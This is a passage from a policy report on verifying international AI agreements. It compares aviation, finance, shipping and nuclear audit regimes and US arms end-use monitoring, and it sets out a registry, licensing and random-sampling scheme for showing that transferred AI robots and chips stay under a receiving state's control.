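The overall score also gives every question the same weight. A state that fails 79 of 790 questions scores 90%, whether the failed questions concern record-keeping or the grounding of unsafe aircraft. ICAO has responded by calculating separate scores for priority questions, which have a significant effect on safety, and for the three groups of questions about enforcement in practice. A verifier assessing an AI regulator would learn more from scores like these than from the overall percentage.

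Another weakness is that scores can be years out of date. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* records 15 safety audits that year and six smaller missions to validate corrections. At 15 audits a year, visiting every member state would take about 13 years, although ICAO visits some sooner because it chooses them partly by risk. When auditors returned to states they had already audited, 50 scores rose by an average of 21 points and 39 fell by an average of 15. In ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the official who now oversees the programme says there is a clear need to explore time limits on old results, but ICAO has not decided to introduce them.

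ICAO publishes its findings and issues a warning, called a Significant Safety Concern, when a deficiency poses an immediate risk, but it cannot ground an airline. It issued one new warning in 2025. Penalties come from other governments. Trager and colleagues describe how the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards. If an authority does not, the agency can bar that country's airlines, even well-run ones, from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies. An airline that wants to serve the largest markets therefore has a reason to press its own government for a better regulator.

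### Finance and shipping: penalties from banks and ports

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Experts from other states assess a country's system in "mutual evaluations", which Harack and colleagues describe as peer certification. The evaluators rate the country's laws against the standards and separately rate its results against 11 "immediate outcomes", so a country can do well on its laws and badly on its results.

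Countries with serious weaknesses may go on one of two lists. FATF (2026) explains that a country on the "grey list" has committed to fixing its deficiencies by agreed deadlines and is subject to increased monitoring. FATF calls on other governments to act against the high-risk countries on the "black list". The Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026), a notice to businesses in New Zealand, reports that FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list in June 2026 and removed Algeria and Namibia. In October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, add that FATF put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

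Banks and governments turn the lists into penalties. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that, after the October meeting, the US Treasury's financial crime agency advised American banks to consider FATF's position on each listed country when reviewing their obligations and risk policies. Iran, North Korea and Burma remain on the black list. FATF asks governments to impose countermeasures on Iran and North Korea, but only to scrutinise transactions involving Burma more closely.

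The removals show that countries respond to listing, but they are weaker evidence that money laundering has fallen. FATF removed Algeria and Namibia after it determined that they had addressed the deficiencies in their action plans. A country can complete such a plan by passing laws, hiring investigators and bringing cases. Nobody knows how much illegal money still passes through its banks, because successful laundering leaves no victim to report it and there is no known total to compare detected cases with. Chip diversion is also hard to measure, because a company that secretly resells 300 chips has a strong incentive to keep its records in order. A plane crash, by contrast, is obvious even if the regulator doesn't report it.

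The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, audits its member states in much the same way as ICAO. Its auditors check whether a state has put the agreed rules into practice, and its staff help states that fall short. Like ICAO, it has no enforcement powers. According to Trager and colleagues, ships from a state that stops complying with important standards can be detained in foreign ports or be unable to enter them, and ships that have called at that state's ports can face costly inspections and delays elsewhere.

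A ship registered in a badly regulated country eventually arrives in a foreign port, where local inspectors can board it and examine its hull, equipment and crew. Aircraft also land at foreign airports. Other governments can therefore check ships and aircraft directly, and may notice when a national regulator has been too lenient. Data centres lack this safeguard, because AI chips may never leave the buyer's country and a customer who uses them over the internet cannot inspect them.

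### Nuclear safeguards: domestic records and outside measurements

Nuclear safeguards are a mixed case. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material. Plant operators record what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and the national authority passes the accounts to the IAEA. The basic calculation would be familiar to any warehouse manager:

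material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA checks a state's nuclear material accounts, but it also sends inspectors to weigh containers, take samples, apply seals and install cameras, because a government could submit false accounts that balance perfectly. Measurements of powders and liquids rarely match the accounts exactly because of measurement error, so inspectors must decide whether a small discrepancy is an error or a theft. Chips are easier to check in this respect because inspectors can count them.

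In some regions, a regional body also inspects operators, adding a level of checking between them and the IAEA. Inspectors for Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, work for the European Commission, not for the government of the country they are inspecting. Brazil and Argentina, which had both pursued nuclear programmes outside full international safeguards, created a joint agency called ABACC in 1991, under which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Both arrangements make it harder for one government to silence its own inspectors. The IAEA shares some equipment and inspections with the two bodies but draws its own conclusions.

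Iraq's case showed the limits of a system built around declarations. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had carried out some of the work at sites it never declared and some at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. A better audit of Iraq's accounts would not have revealed the programme, because the accounts covered only declared material.

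The following year, the IAEA did its own analysis of samples from North Korea's nuclear facilities and found signs that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. An inspector who had reviewed only the national authority's records would have had no reason to doubt them.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, extended checks beyond declared nuclear material. A state that adopts it must also report on uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of past work. They can then look for inconsistencies, such as a factory that makes parts for which the state has declared no use. The protocol binds only states that accept it, and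 the IAEA's 2024 results showed that the agency often cannot yet rule out undeclared activities even in those states.

After Iraq, the IAEA also began to consider intelligence from member states. Trager and colleagues explain that the agency limited how many staff could see this material, made them sign confidentiality agreements and kept its own ability to test whether it was true. They cite research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who argue that these protections led governments to share more. An AI organisation could also use intelligence to look for data centres missing from a regulator's list. It would need to be able to test that intelligence independently, because a rival government might supply false or selective information.

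### Do good scores mean good conduct?

ICAO's main evidence that its audits improve safety is a comparison of actual and projected fatal accidents. For the projection, ICAO applies the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 to the growing traffic of later years. Far fewer fatal accidents happened than this would predict. The improvement is real, but the comparison cannot show how much of it came from the audits. ICAO acknowledges that other factors contributed, including better technology, oversight measures and growing concern about safety. The comparison also does not test whether the states with the best audit scores had the fewest accidents.

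Fatal accidents are now so rare that such a test would be difficult for many countries. In 2025 there were four among about 38 million flights, or 0.11 per million departures. A small country with 10,000 departures a year and a fatal accident rate fifty times the world average would still have only one fatal accident every 18 years on average, and until then its record would look perfect. The number of deaths is even less informative. It rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because one crash killed 260 people. An AI regulator whose main purpose was to prevent rare disasters would be just as hard to judge by its results.

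Without good data on outcomes, auditors have to judge a regulator by its procedures, so a government may write a procedure because an auditor will ask for it, and then ignore it. In 2026 ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to assess how authorities oversee airlines' safety management, and the course covered how to distinguish a process that formally exists from one with "meaningful application in practice".

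ICAO also publishes its questions in advance, and gave states more than eight months to study the latest edition. This is fair to states and makes auditors more consistent, but it also lets a government prepare for exactly what auditors will check. Nigeria's recent improvement could reflect better oversight or just better preparation. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country scored 70.1% in its 2023 audit and 91.5% after a validation mission in April 2026. On an audit of 790 questions, that would mean satisfying the auditors on about 170 more. ICAO sent a team to Abuja for a week to examine the evidence, so the higher score did not rest only on documents submitted remotely. But a validation mission concentrates on problems that auditors have already identified, and a government that has corrected those may still have others.

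Political pressure on ratings is harder to document because governments usually apply it in private, but the rules make it possible. States asked ICAO to postpone ten audits or other activities between 2022 and 2024, and there were seven more postponements in 2025. A state may have an innocent reason for asking, such as a staff shortage, but a postponement also gives it time to prepare. At FATF, governments that are themselves evaluated decide which countries go on the lists. The recent listings of Bulgaria, an EU member, and Monaco, a very rich state, show that EU membership and wealth do not guarantee that a country stays off the lists. They do not show whether FATF would treat a major power the same way.

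Nuclear enforcement is more openly political. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the great powers have divergent interests and any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Trager and colleagues consider this too slow and politicised for AI, which is one reason they prefer trade restrictions that each state applies under its own law. They cite a study in which Steven Hoffman and colleagues concluded that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to succeed. This supports trade penalties, but members of a trade treaty often comply because they gain from the trade itself, and a safety agreement with trade penalties attached may not give them the same reason to comply.

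Audits can be useful even if some scores don't accurately measure conduct. A government may not know that its regulator has too few inspectors until an outsider asks to see their training records. An audit can also lead other countries to help. After ICAO found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training there, France, Britain and Singapore donated courses, and the country resolved the concern. The worldwide score for qualified staff has risen by nearly 15 points since 2014, the largest increase of any group of questions, and trained staff are useful even if a government hired them to please auditors.

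Publicity adds to the pressure. ICAO's public website, *Safety Audit Results*, lets anyone compare a state's scores with those of other states and with the world average, so ministers who neglect the regulator can no longer assume that nobody abroad will notice. But audits are better at exposing an incapable regulator than at making a government fix it, and much neglect remains after auditors have pointed it out. In 2025 they recorded 2,862 new findings and closed 985.

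### What AI regulators could borrow

The feature most worth copying from aviation is the distinction between having rules and applying them. An auditor assessing the agency that oversees the buyer's 10,000 chips should ask for every case in which the agency's count disagreed with a company's records, and find out what the agency did next. This would be more useful than spending much time on the wording of the law against resale. Rating laws and results separately, as FATF does, would prevent a well-drafted law from hiding poor results.

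An AI agreement could adopt the nuclear safeguards practice of combining domestic accounts with outside measurements. The domestic regulator would keep the full list of chips, and international inspectors would count a random sample. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could track the location and ownership of AI chips, much as the IAEA helps to track nuclear material. The organisation could then compare each country's declared stock with chip makers' sales records. Joint teams like those of Brazil and Argentina might suit two rivals that each wanted to see inside the other's system, if both had roughly as much to reveal.

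Trade penalties would only partly carry over to AI. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, so a seller could withhold the next shipment from a country that failed an audit. Restricting imports would be harder, because software doesn't pass through ports and a finished product may show no trace of the AI used to design it. A country that bought chips mainly for its own use and sold few AI products abroad would also have less to lose than an airline that depended on flights to New York.

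Aviation changes slowly compared with AI. ICAO's auditors used the 2020 edition of their questions until the middle of 2025. About a third of member states have trouble setting up procedures to update their own rules promptly when international ones change. An AI standard based on the amount of computation used in training could become obsolete much faster than aviation standards do. A rule that a country must be able to locate its chips would stay useful longer, because it would not depend on what current algorithms could do with them.

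The largest difference between aviation and AI agreements is in what governments want. No government benefits when its airliners crash, so a poor aviation regulator is usually short of money, skill or independence, and audits are good at finding those faults. If a government decides to break its promise not to pass on AI chips, a capable regulator may just conceal the violation better. A good audit score should therefore make a verifier less worried about theft or illegal sales by companies, but not about a violation ordered by the government.

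Great powers would also have to accept more oversight under an AI regime than they do under the nuclear one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons, and the five permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in keeping their exemption. They have no such shared interest in AI, where the most important countries to check would include the most powerful. Trager and colleagues expect some of the leading AI states to run their own assessments of foreign regulators alongside the international ones, as the United States does in aviation. Those states would trust their own evidence more. But if they also made direct monitoring of foreign companies a condition of trade, other countries would have less reason to seek an international certificate.

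## How could a state show that transferred AI devices remain under its control?

Harack and colleagues briefly describe an agreement that, their footnote suggests, may call for indirect verification. One state transfers AI-enabled devices to another, which guarantees that it will not pass them on to any other state. They cite exporters' limits on the re-export of weapons as a precedent. The receiving state would have to use its domestic regulation to demonstrate verifiably that it will keep control of the devices, in a way that makes diversion or theft unlikely.

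Harack and colleagues do not describe the regulation or what the sending state would examine. The scheme below is therefore a reconstruction, which combines tools they discuss for other agreements, such as chip registries and random inspections, with methods from export control.

Domestic control means that the receiving state keeps physical and legal hold of the devices, so that diversion or theft is unlikely. An inspector can confirm that every device is in place on a given day, but whether somebody takes one later depends on locks, guards, laws and the people who enforce them. The sender therefore also has to judge the receiving state's institutions. Even a sender with unlimited access to the devices would need some indirect evidence, because the receiving state is promising to keep control of them in the future.

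### Five claims inside one promise

Suppose a state receives 10,000 robots that build roads and power lines. Saying that the robots remain under its control involves at least five claims, some of which could be false even if the others are true.

| Claim | Direct check | What could stand in for it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is in the country | An inspector finds it there | Customs records, or the delay of signals sent to it |
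| The licensed holder has it | An inspector finds it on the holder's site and asks who controls it | The holder's licence, stock lists and maintenance bills |
| Nobody abroad operates it remotely | Technicians examine its network connections and logs | Customer contracts and lists of user accounts |
| Nobody has altered it or stripped it for parts | Technicians open it and test it | Unbroken seals and repair records |
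| The holder would notice and report a loss | The verifier arranges for a robot to disappear and times the report | Past theft reports and police files |

A robot's location alone cannot show that it remains under a state's control, because it may have been stolen without leaving the country, or it may have lost its most valuable chip without leaving its owner's yard. The holder's identity also needs checking, because a licensed company may secretly belong to someone who could not have obtained a licence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes software that searches corporate filings and other public records for hidden owners before a sale. The software cannot monitor buyers after the sale, so a licence becomes weaker evidence over time.

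A guarantee not to pass robots to another state might not forbid remote use, which is already an important gap in controls on chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy restricted chips. Negotiators would have to forbid remote use expressly, and the absence of such use would then be the hardest of the five claims to prove. Logs cannot rule out a hidden connection, though they may show that every known one is legitimate. Harack and colleagues explain that, for a data centre, the prover would have to show that no other equipment in the building could send signals out, and transmitters keep getting smaller and easier to hide.

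Technicians checking for missing parts need to know which parts matter. A thief might take a robot's AI chip and leave the other 200 kilograms of machinery. Checking whether the robot can complete a test computation within a set time might reveal the theft, but weighing the robot would not.

The claim about reporting concerns how people behave, so the most direct check is a drill. The verifier and a senior official could agree to remove a robot without telling its custodian, then see how long the report took to arrive. This would be a good test of competence but a poor test of honesty, because a government that knew about the drill could make sure that this particular loss was reported promptly.

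### A registry, licences and inspections

Before the robots left the factory, the maker would give each one an identity that is hard to copy, and the receiving state's regulator would enter all 10,000 in a registry. Harack and colleagues describe a similar registry for chips, which lists each chip's identifier and current owner. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain a private key that could serve as the identifier, but researchers still question how well such keys resist theft. If officials update the registry only after physical inspections, a much cheaper tag might be enough, such as glitter in adhesive. The flecks settle in a random pattern that is very hard to reproduce, and an inspector can compare it with a photograph taken at the factory. A robot would need separate identities for its body and its chip, since a thief could separate them.

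Officials from both states would check the whole consignment on arrival, because every later check depends on the starting list. The regulator would then license the companies that would use the robots. Each licence would name a person responsible for the robots, set storage standards and require written permission for any sale, loan, repair abroad or remote access by a foreigner.

Licensed companies would count their robots every week and report any that were missing within 24 hours. Scrapped robots would stay in the registry until an official had watched them being destroyed. Without that rule, a company could write off a working robot as scrap and sell it.

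The regulator's own inspectors would visit without warning and compare the robots on site with the registry. Customs officers would also have the registry and would stop any robot leaving without a permit. They would probably catch a robot in a shipping container more often than a chip in a suitcase, so the border check would work better for whole devices than for parts.

The less likely a company was to be caught cheating, the larger the penalty would have to be to deter it. Officials who took bribes to overlook a sale would also need to face penalties.

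The maker could provide a separate source of information, since it may receive repair requests and orders for spare parts from places where it has sold nothing. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters of advanced chips to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which describes the version introduced in May 2025. The receiving government could not easily suppress a report that a foreign company sent to a foreign regulator.

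### What the sending state would see

The receiving state would show the sender its law, staffing, inspection records and prosecutions, and would let the sender re-inspect a random sample of robots.

The law is the easiest of these to show and, as with aviation audits, probably the least informative. Its exemptions deserve the closest reading, because if the army or the security services may hold robots without a licence, the law does not cover the most likely way for the government to divert them.

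The sender can use simple arithmetic to check whether there are enough inspectors to carry out the reported inspections. If an inspector can examine five robots a day and works 200 days a year, ten inspectors could examine 10,000 robots in a year, while two would need five years. If two inspectors reported 10,000 inspections in one year, each would have had to examine 25 robots a day, and the sender should ask for an explanation.

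Inspection records are more convincing when they include some discrepancies. Among 10,000 working machines, some will be at the wrong site, under repair or wrongly labelled, so a regulator that has never recorded a discrepancy is probably not inspecting carefully. Prosecutions are harder to interpret, because a year without any could mean that nobody stole a robot or that nobody investigated. As with an audit of a chip regulator, the sender would learn more by following individual cases through the files.

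Re-inspection lets the sender check the regulator's work as well as the robots. If half the sample is robots that the regulator inspected in the past month, the sender can compare its own findings with the regulator's. If the two often disagreed, the sender would have reason to distrust the regulator's records for robots that the sender has not seen.

The receiving state may not want to reveal where all its robots are. Harack and colleagues describe a tool that could help, called a cryptographic commitment. Each night the regulator would run the registry through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and give the sender only that string. Any change to the file would produce a different string. When the sender chose 300 robots to inspect, the regulator would reveal their entries, and the sender could check them against the string it already held.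 If the regulator arranged hashes of the individual entries in a structure called a Merkle tree, the sender could check the 300 without seeing the other 9,700. The regulator could still enter a false location, but it could not change the entry after learning which robots the sender had picked.

### How much can a sample of 300 reveal?

If the sender draws 300 of the 10,000 robots at random, each missing robot has a 3% chance of being in the sample and a 97% chance of escaping it. The chance of finding at least one missing robot is approximately:

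1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

N is the number of robots in the registry, n is the number in the sample and m is the number missing. If 100 are missing, the chance that all of them escape is about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 5%, so the sender has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to 46%. A larger sample helps most with small losses:

| Robots missing | Sample of 300 | Sample of 1,000 |
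|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 20 | 46% | 88% |
| 50 | 78% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% |

The sender would need to inspect about 1,390 robots to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 20, and 9,500 to have the same chance of detecting the loss of one. Sampling therefore suits an agreement that can tolerate a few losses but not a few hundred. It would be a poor way to protect devices so dangerous that losing one would be a disaster.

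A sample of 300 robots has about a 95% chance of detecting a 1% loss, whether the fleet contains 10,000 robots or a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 robots, so a sender that wants to detect the loss of a given number of robots has to enlarge the sample as the fleet grows.

Repeated sampling also helps. If 20 robots stay missing for a year, four quarterly samples of 300 have a 91% chance of including at least one of them. A clean sample, with no robots missing, lowers the sender's suspicion more when the suspected loss is larger. If the sender initially thought there was a 10% chance that 100 robots were gone, one clean sample would reduce that to about 0.5%. If the suspected loss was 20 robots, the same result would reduce the 10% only to 5.7%.

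All these figures assume that inspectors notice when a robot in their sample is missing. But a government that has sold 100 robots could present substitutes. A sample of 300 will include only about three of the missing robots, and rarely more than seven, so the government needs a handful of substitutes, not 100. If inspectors cannot tell a substitute from the original, the chance of detection falls from 95% to zero, and a larger sample will not raise it unless the government runs out of substitutes. If inspectors have a 10% chance of recognising each substitute, the chance of detection is about 26%. The quality of the identity tags can therefore matter more than the size of the sample.

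A government could also show the same robot twice. If each inspector checked five robots a day, six inspectors would need ten working days to check 300. That is long enough for the government to move a robot from a site visited on Monday to one due for inspection on Thursday and, with a copied label, pass it off as a different machine. The sender could use more inspectors and finish in two days, forbid movement between sites during the inspection, or attach its own tag to each robot it inspects. Inspecting by video would be cheaper and faster, but Avellar warns that video is easier to stage than a physical visit and that AI can now generate a false feed.

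A more ordinary problem is that some robots will be absent for legitimate reasons. At any time, perhaps 5% are in workshops, in transit or on remote sites, so an honest government would be unable to produce about 15 of the 300 on the day. If another 100 robots had been sold, that number would rise to about 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sender would therefore need to see every absent robot within a fixed period. A two-week deadline would give an honest company time to retrieve a robot from a distant mountain, but it would also give a dishonest one time to borrow back a robot it had sold.

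### Willing, weak and complicit receivers

In the first case, a government wants to keep its promise and has the means to do so. It employs ten inspectors, reports 14 losses in a year and has a police file for each. The sender finds every robot in its sample, and its findings match the regulator's. These results make a large loss unlikely, and the regulator's records give the sender some reason to expect that the robots will stay where they are between visits. The government also benefits, because it can distinguish itself from less careful buyers without letting foreign inspectors examine every robot.

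A second government is equally sincere but has only two inspectors and a registry that is months out of date. The sender looks for 300 of the 10,000 robots and cannot find six. The best estimate is that 200 of all the robots are missing, and the true number is probably between about 75 and 430. The scheme has revealed a serious problem, perhaps before the government knew about it. The sender could respond by paying for more inspectors, delaying the next delivery or limiting the robots to a few well-guarded sites.

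Private auditors could also supply the missing inspectors. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that the United States require importers of certain goods to hire accredited firms to look for diversion, including through on-site inspections. The Bureau of Industry and Security would accredit and oversee these firms. Because importers would pay the auditors, the auditors would have a reason to be lenient, but they would also know that the bureau could put them out of business. This would be an improvement for a weak regulator. The bureau is short of resources too, and according to Avellar, even the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for it for 2027 would not fully meet its needs. As of July 2026, no accreditation system for such auditors existed.

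A third government has itself secretly sold 100 robots to an ally. Its law and staffing may be as good as the first government's, but its registry falsely lists the robots at army depots, customs officers have orders to let certain trucks through, and the police have opened no investigation. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show others its laws and even its enforcement of them, but can hardly prove that it is not secretly acting against them. Similarly, they note that a state that opens its regulator's information system to foreign inspectors may be keeping a second, secret system with the real figures.

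Only two parts of the scheme have much chance of catching this complicit government. One is information from outside its control, such as the maker's repair requests or foreign intelligence. The other is the random sample, provided that the sender chooses the robots, reaches them quickly and can recognise substitutes. The sample is a direct check, and against such a government the indirect parts of the scheme mainly provide a list for the sample to test.

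The complicit government can also pretend to be too weak to prevent theft. When the sender finds that robots are missing, the government can blame thieves, promise reforms and ask for money to hire inspectors. It could even report the 100 robots as stolen before anyone looked for them, since a loss of 1% in a year might seem normal for valuable machines on open building sites. The sender could compare the rate with losses of the same model elsewhere. It could also ask for the wreckage of any robot reported destroyed, but that wouldn't help it check reports of theft.

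One solution is to apply the same penalty however the state explains a loss. Harack and colleagues mention an arrangement in which every state takes responsibility for all the chips within its borders and continuously demonstrates this to the others. The sender of the robots might subtract every missing robot from the next delivery, whether the government sold it or a thief took it. The sender would no longer need to prove intent, and the government would have a reason to prevent thefts. But a weak government would be penalized for thefts it had tried to stop, and it might hide losses that it would otherwise have reported. A smaller deduction for losses reported within 24 hours would reduce that temptation, but it would also reduce the penalty for a government that sold a robot and quickly reported it stolen.

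Under every version of the scheme, the sender must still judge the receiving government's intentions. Harack and colleagues conclude that, apart from general political alignment, a receiving state has great difficulty showing that its controls on staff and equipment are systematic and sufficient. The sender might reasonably accept the indirect scheme from an ally with no motive to resell the robots, but refuse to sell to a rival with the same laws and number of inspectors.

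### The receiver's fear of hidden control

The receiving state also worries that the sender may have kept some control over the devices. Harack and colleagues give an example from *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The United States considered sharing sensitive nuclear control technology with Pakistan to help it secure its arsenal. The Pakistani government worried that the technology might let the United States prevent Pakistan from using its own weapons, and no method available at the time could determine whether it would.

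Pakistan did accept other help. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, the Bush administration shared best practices and technical measures against unauthorised or accidental use, and supplied equipment for detecting nuclear material. Pakistan also strengthened its export-control laws, introduced new personnel security measures and began scanning containers at Port Qasim for nuclear material. A buyer of robots might offer similar domestic controls as evidence, but Pakistan's did not satisfy the Stimson Center, which judged that opportunities for theft or diversion there were growing.

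Some kinds of help probably cause more suspicion than others. Pakistan could test a radiation detector at a port, and a faulty one would not disable a weapon. A lock inside a warhead is much more dangerous if its designer has kept a key. The United States also shared with the Soviet Union the technology of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. A state that receives a design can build the lock itself, so it has less reason to fear a foreign key than if it had received a finished lock.

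AI devices would raise the same problem, because the features that protect them from thieves could also give the sender power over the owner. A robot that stops working unless it regularly receives a digital licence is of little use to a thief. If the sender issues the licences, it can also stop all 10,000 robots during a political dispute. If the receiver issues them, it can keep using the robots after leaving the agreement, and a complicit government can license a robot that it has sold abroad. Harack and colleagues discuss dividing the power among several parties, who would vote on issuing licences. If every party had to agree, each would have a veto, and destroying one party's key could stop all future licences. A majority rule would avoid both problems, but the receiver would then have to trust the other key holders not to vote together against it.

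The receiver cannot solve the problem by taking a few robots apart. A complete examination would destroy an advanced chip, and according to Harack and colleagues there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so the receiver could find dozens of clean chips and still know little about the ones in use. Random sampling works for the sender because an inspector can notice a missing robot, but it works much less well for the receiver, which is looking for a feature that its tests may not detect.

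A jointly run inspection facility would help with simpler parts. Harack and colleagues propose one where both sides can watch each other test the hardware. If each side tested the robots alone, the last to handle them could secretly alter them. The facility would also have to inspect software, and updates after delivery would create further problems. An update from the maker can repair a security flaw or install a hidden means of control. A receiver that refuses all updates prevents the maker from adding hidden controls this way, but leaves security flaws unrepaired.

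### Data-centre chips and mobile devices

Domestic control is easier to show for chips in a data centre than for robots, because the chips normally stay in their racks and the building has a limited number of exits. Inspectors can count the chips once and then monitor the exits, for example with the security cameras that Scher and Thiergart propose. Harack and colleagues also propose seals and sensors that reveal tampering without revealing what the chips compute. They think it very unlikely that inspectors using only their own senses would learn highly sensitive information, since they would see little beyond the layout, the equipment and its connections.

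Even so, someone has to check what passes through the exits. Chips often fail, and operators want to replace them quickly. Each replacement gives an operator the chance to remove a working chip and call it broken. The verifier could send an inspector to watch every repair, but nobody knows how much this would slow down a large data centre. It could instead require operators to keep all failed chips, so that an inspector could match them with the registry at the next visit.

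Robots, vehicles and weapons leave their buildings as part of their normal work, so their absence is not evidence of diversion. They may also be out of contact for long periods. Harack and colleagues suggest that a sealed container of chips should automatically have to be brought in for reinspection if it loses contact for longer than a set time. This rule could be adapted for mobile devices. The limit might be seconds for a container and a month for a robot in the mountains, but a thief would then have up to a month before anyone had to look for the robot. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining a chip registry with location checks based on signal delay, but these checks would be of little help while a device was switched off or out of contact.

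Weapons are even harder to check, because the receiving state may refuse to say where they are or let foreigners examine them closely. Harack and colleagues warn that an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. The registry could list the military unit responsible for each weapon instead of the weapon's location, and the unit could bring weapons selected for inspection to a neutral site. This would keep the location of its bases secret, but it would also give a complicit government advance notice of which weapons it had to borrow back or imitate.

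A count of mobile devices also cannot detect theft of the AI models they carry. Harack and colleagues note that a thief could steal a model stored on a robot without encryption. Someone could copy the model overnight and return the robot by morning, with its chip still inside and its seals apparently intact. The registry, the licence and the sender's inspection would not reveal the copy, even if it was already running in another country. Encryption tied to the individual device might prevent such theft, but Harack and colleagues consider the necessary hardware speculative. A sender more concerned about the model than the robot would do better to sell robots with a less capable model, or to keep the model in its own data centre and let the robots connect to it. With the second option, the receiver would depend on the sender whenever a robot needed the model.

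## What do checks on exported weapons and chips show?

Governments that export weapons and AI chips already try to confirm that the goods stay where they were sent. Most of the published evidence is American, because the United States sells many of both and its auditors publish the problems they find. No American programme tests the whole robot scheme, but together the programmes have used serial-number inventories, surprise refusals, self-reporting by a receiving army and penalties for buyers that nobody can inspect.

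An arms deal usually begins with an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and for what, and often promises not to pass them on without the exporter's consent. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), groups the promises foreign governments make to Washington by whether they concern the weapons' purpose, transfer or security. A dishonest buyer would sign too, so the signature is almost no evidence of where the weapons will end up. But the certificate makes a later unauthorized resale a clear violation, and it can give the exporter a right to inspect.

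### Weapons sold by companies

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers weapons that American companies sell abroad. Officials may check a deal before licensing it, between licence and shipment, or after delivery. They try to confirm that the buyer is genuine and that it uses and stores the weapons as agreed. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises the department's figures for 2024 and 2025, and the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter those for 2022:

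| Fiscal year | Checks begun | Checks closed | Share unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | Over a third |
| 2025 | Over 390 | Over 350 | 27% |

Officials choose which deals to check, partly with a watch list of about 295,000 names, so the sample leans towards suspicious ones. These figures therefore do not show that a quarter of American weapons go astray. If officials became better at picking out suspicious deals, the failure rate would rise even if buyers behaved no worse.

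An unfavourable result also rarely means that officials found a weapon missing. In 2025 there were roughly 95 such results, and refusal to cooperate was a cause in 55 of them. In 20 cases officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Only five involved a lack of secure storage. When the check comes before shipment, the department can refuse the licence, which serves the programme's aim of preventing diversion.

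The regional samples are too small to use for ranking countries. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, while the rate in sub-Saharan Africa fell from 40% to 10%. South and Central Asia accounted for only 4% of the checks begun in 2025, or about 16, so a few cases could explain the rise.

Routine Blue Lantern checks in Ukraine stopped after Russia invaded in 2022. For a time, the State Department relied on the Ukrainian embassy in Washington to verify transactions, so the checks depended on the word of the receiving country's own government.

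### Weapons supplied by the Pentagon

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers weapons that the American government itself supplies. For sensitive items such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices, American staff are supposed to inspect the storage sites and count every item by serial number. A recipient government needs the State Department's written consent to transfer the weapons, dispose of them or change their use.

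Staff could not count the weapons in Ukraine in the first months of the war, because the embassy in Kyiv had closed. They resumed limited counts inside the country by October 2022. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, in June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of sensitive items, or 59%. Overdue items are not necessarily missing. Task & Purpose, a military news site, points out that the audit did not examine whether anyone had stolen, lost or misused the weapons.

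The United States was partly at fault. Its armed services did not always send serial numbers to the Pentagon's database before they shipped the weapons, and staff did not always enter them promptly. Ukrainian soldiers could count the weapons they had, but nobody could tell whether the count was right without a complete list of what had been shipped.

By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen to 12%, worth $200 million, although the total value of the weapons had grown to $2.61 billion. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes the drop to better American procedures and a new rule that let Ukraine's armed forces report their own inventories using bar-code scanners. The Intercept (2025) reports that the United States had also increased its monitoring staff.

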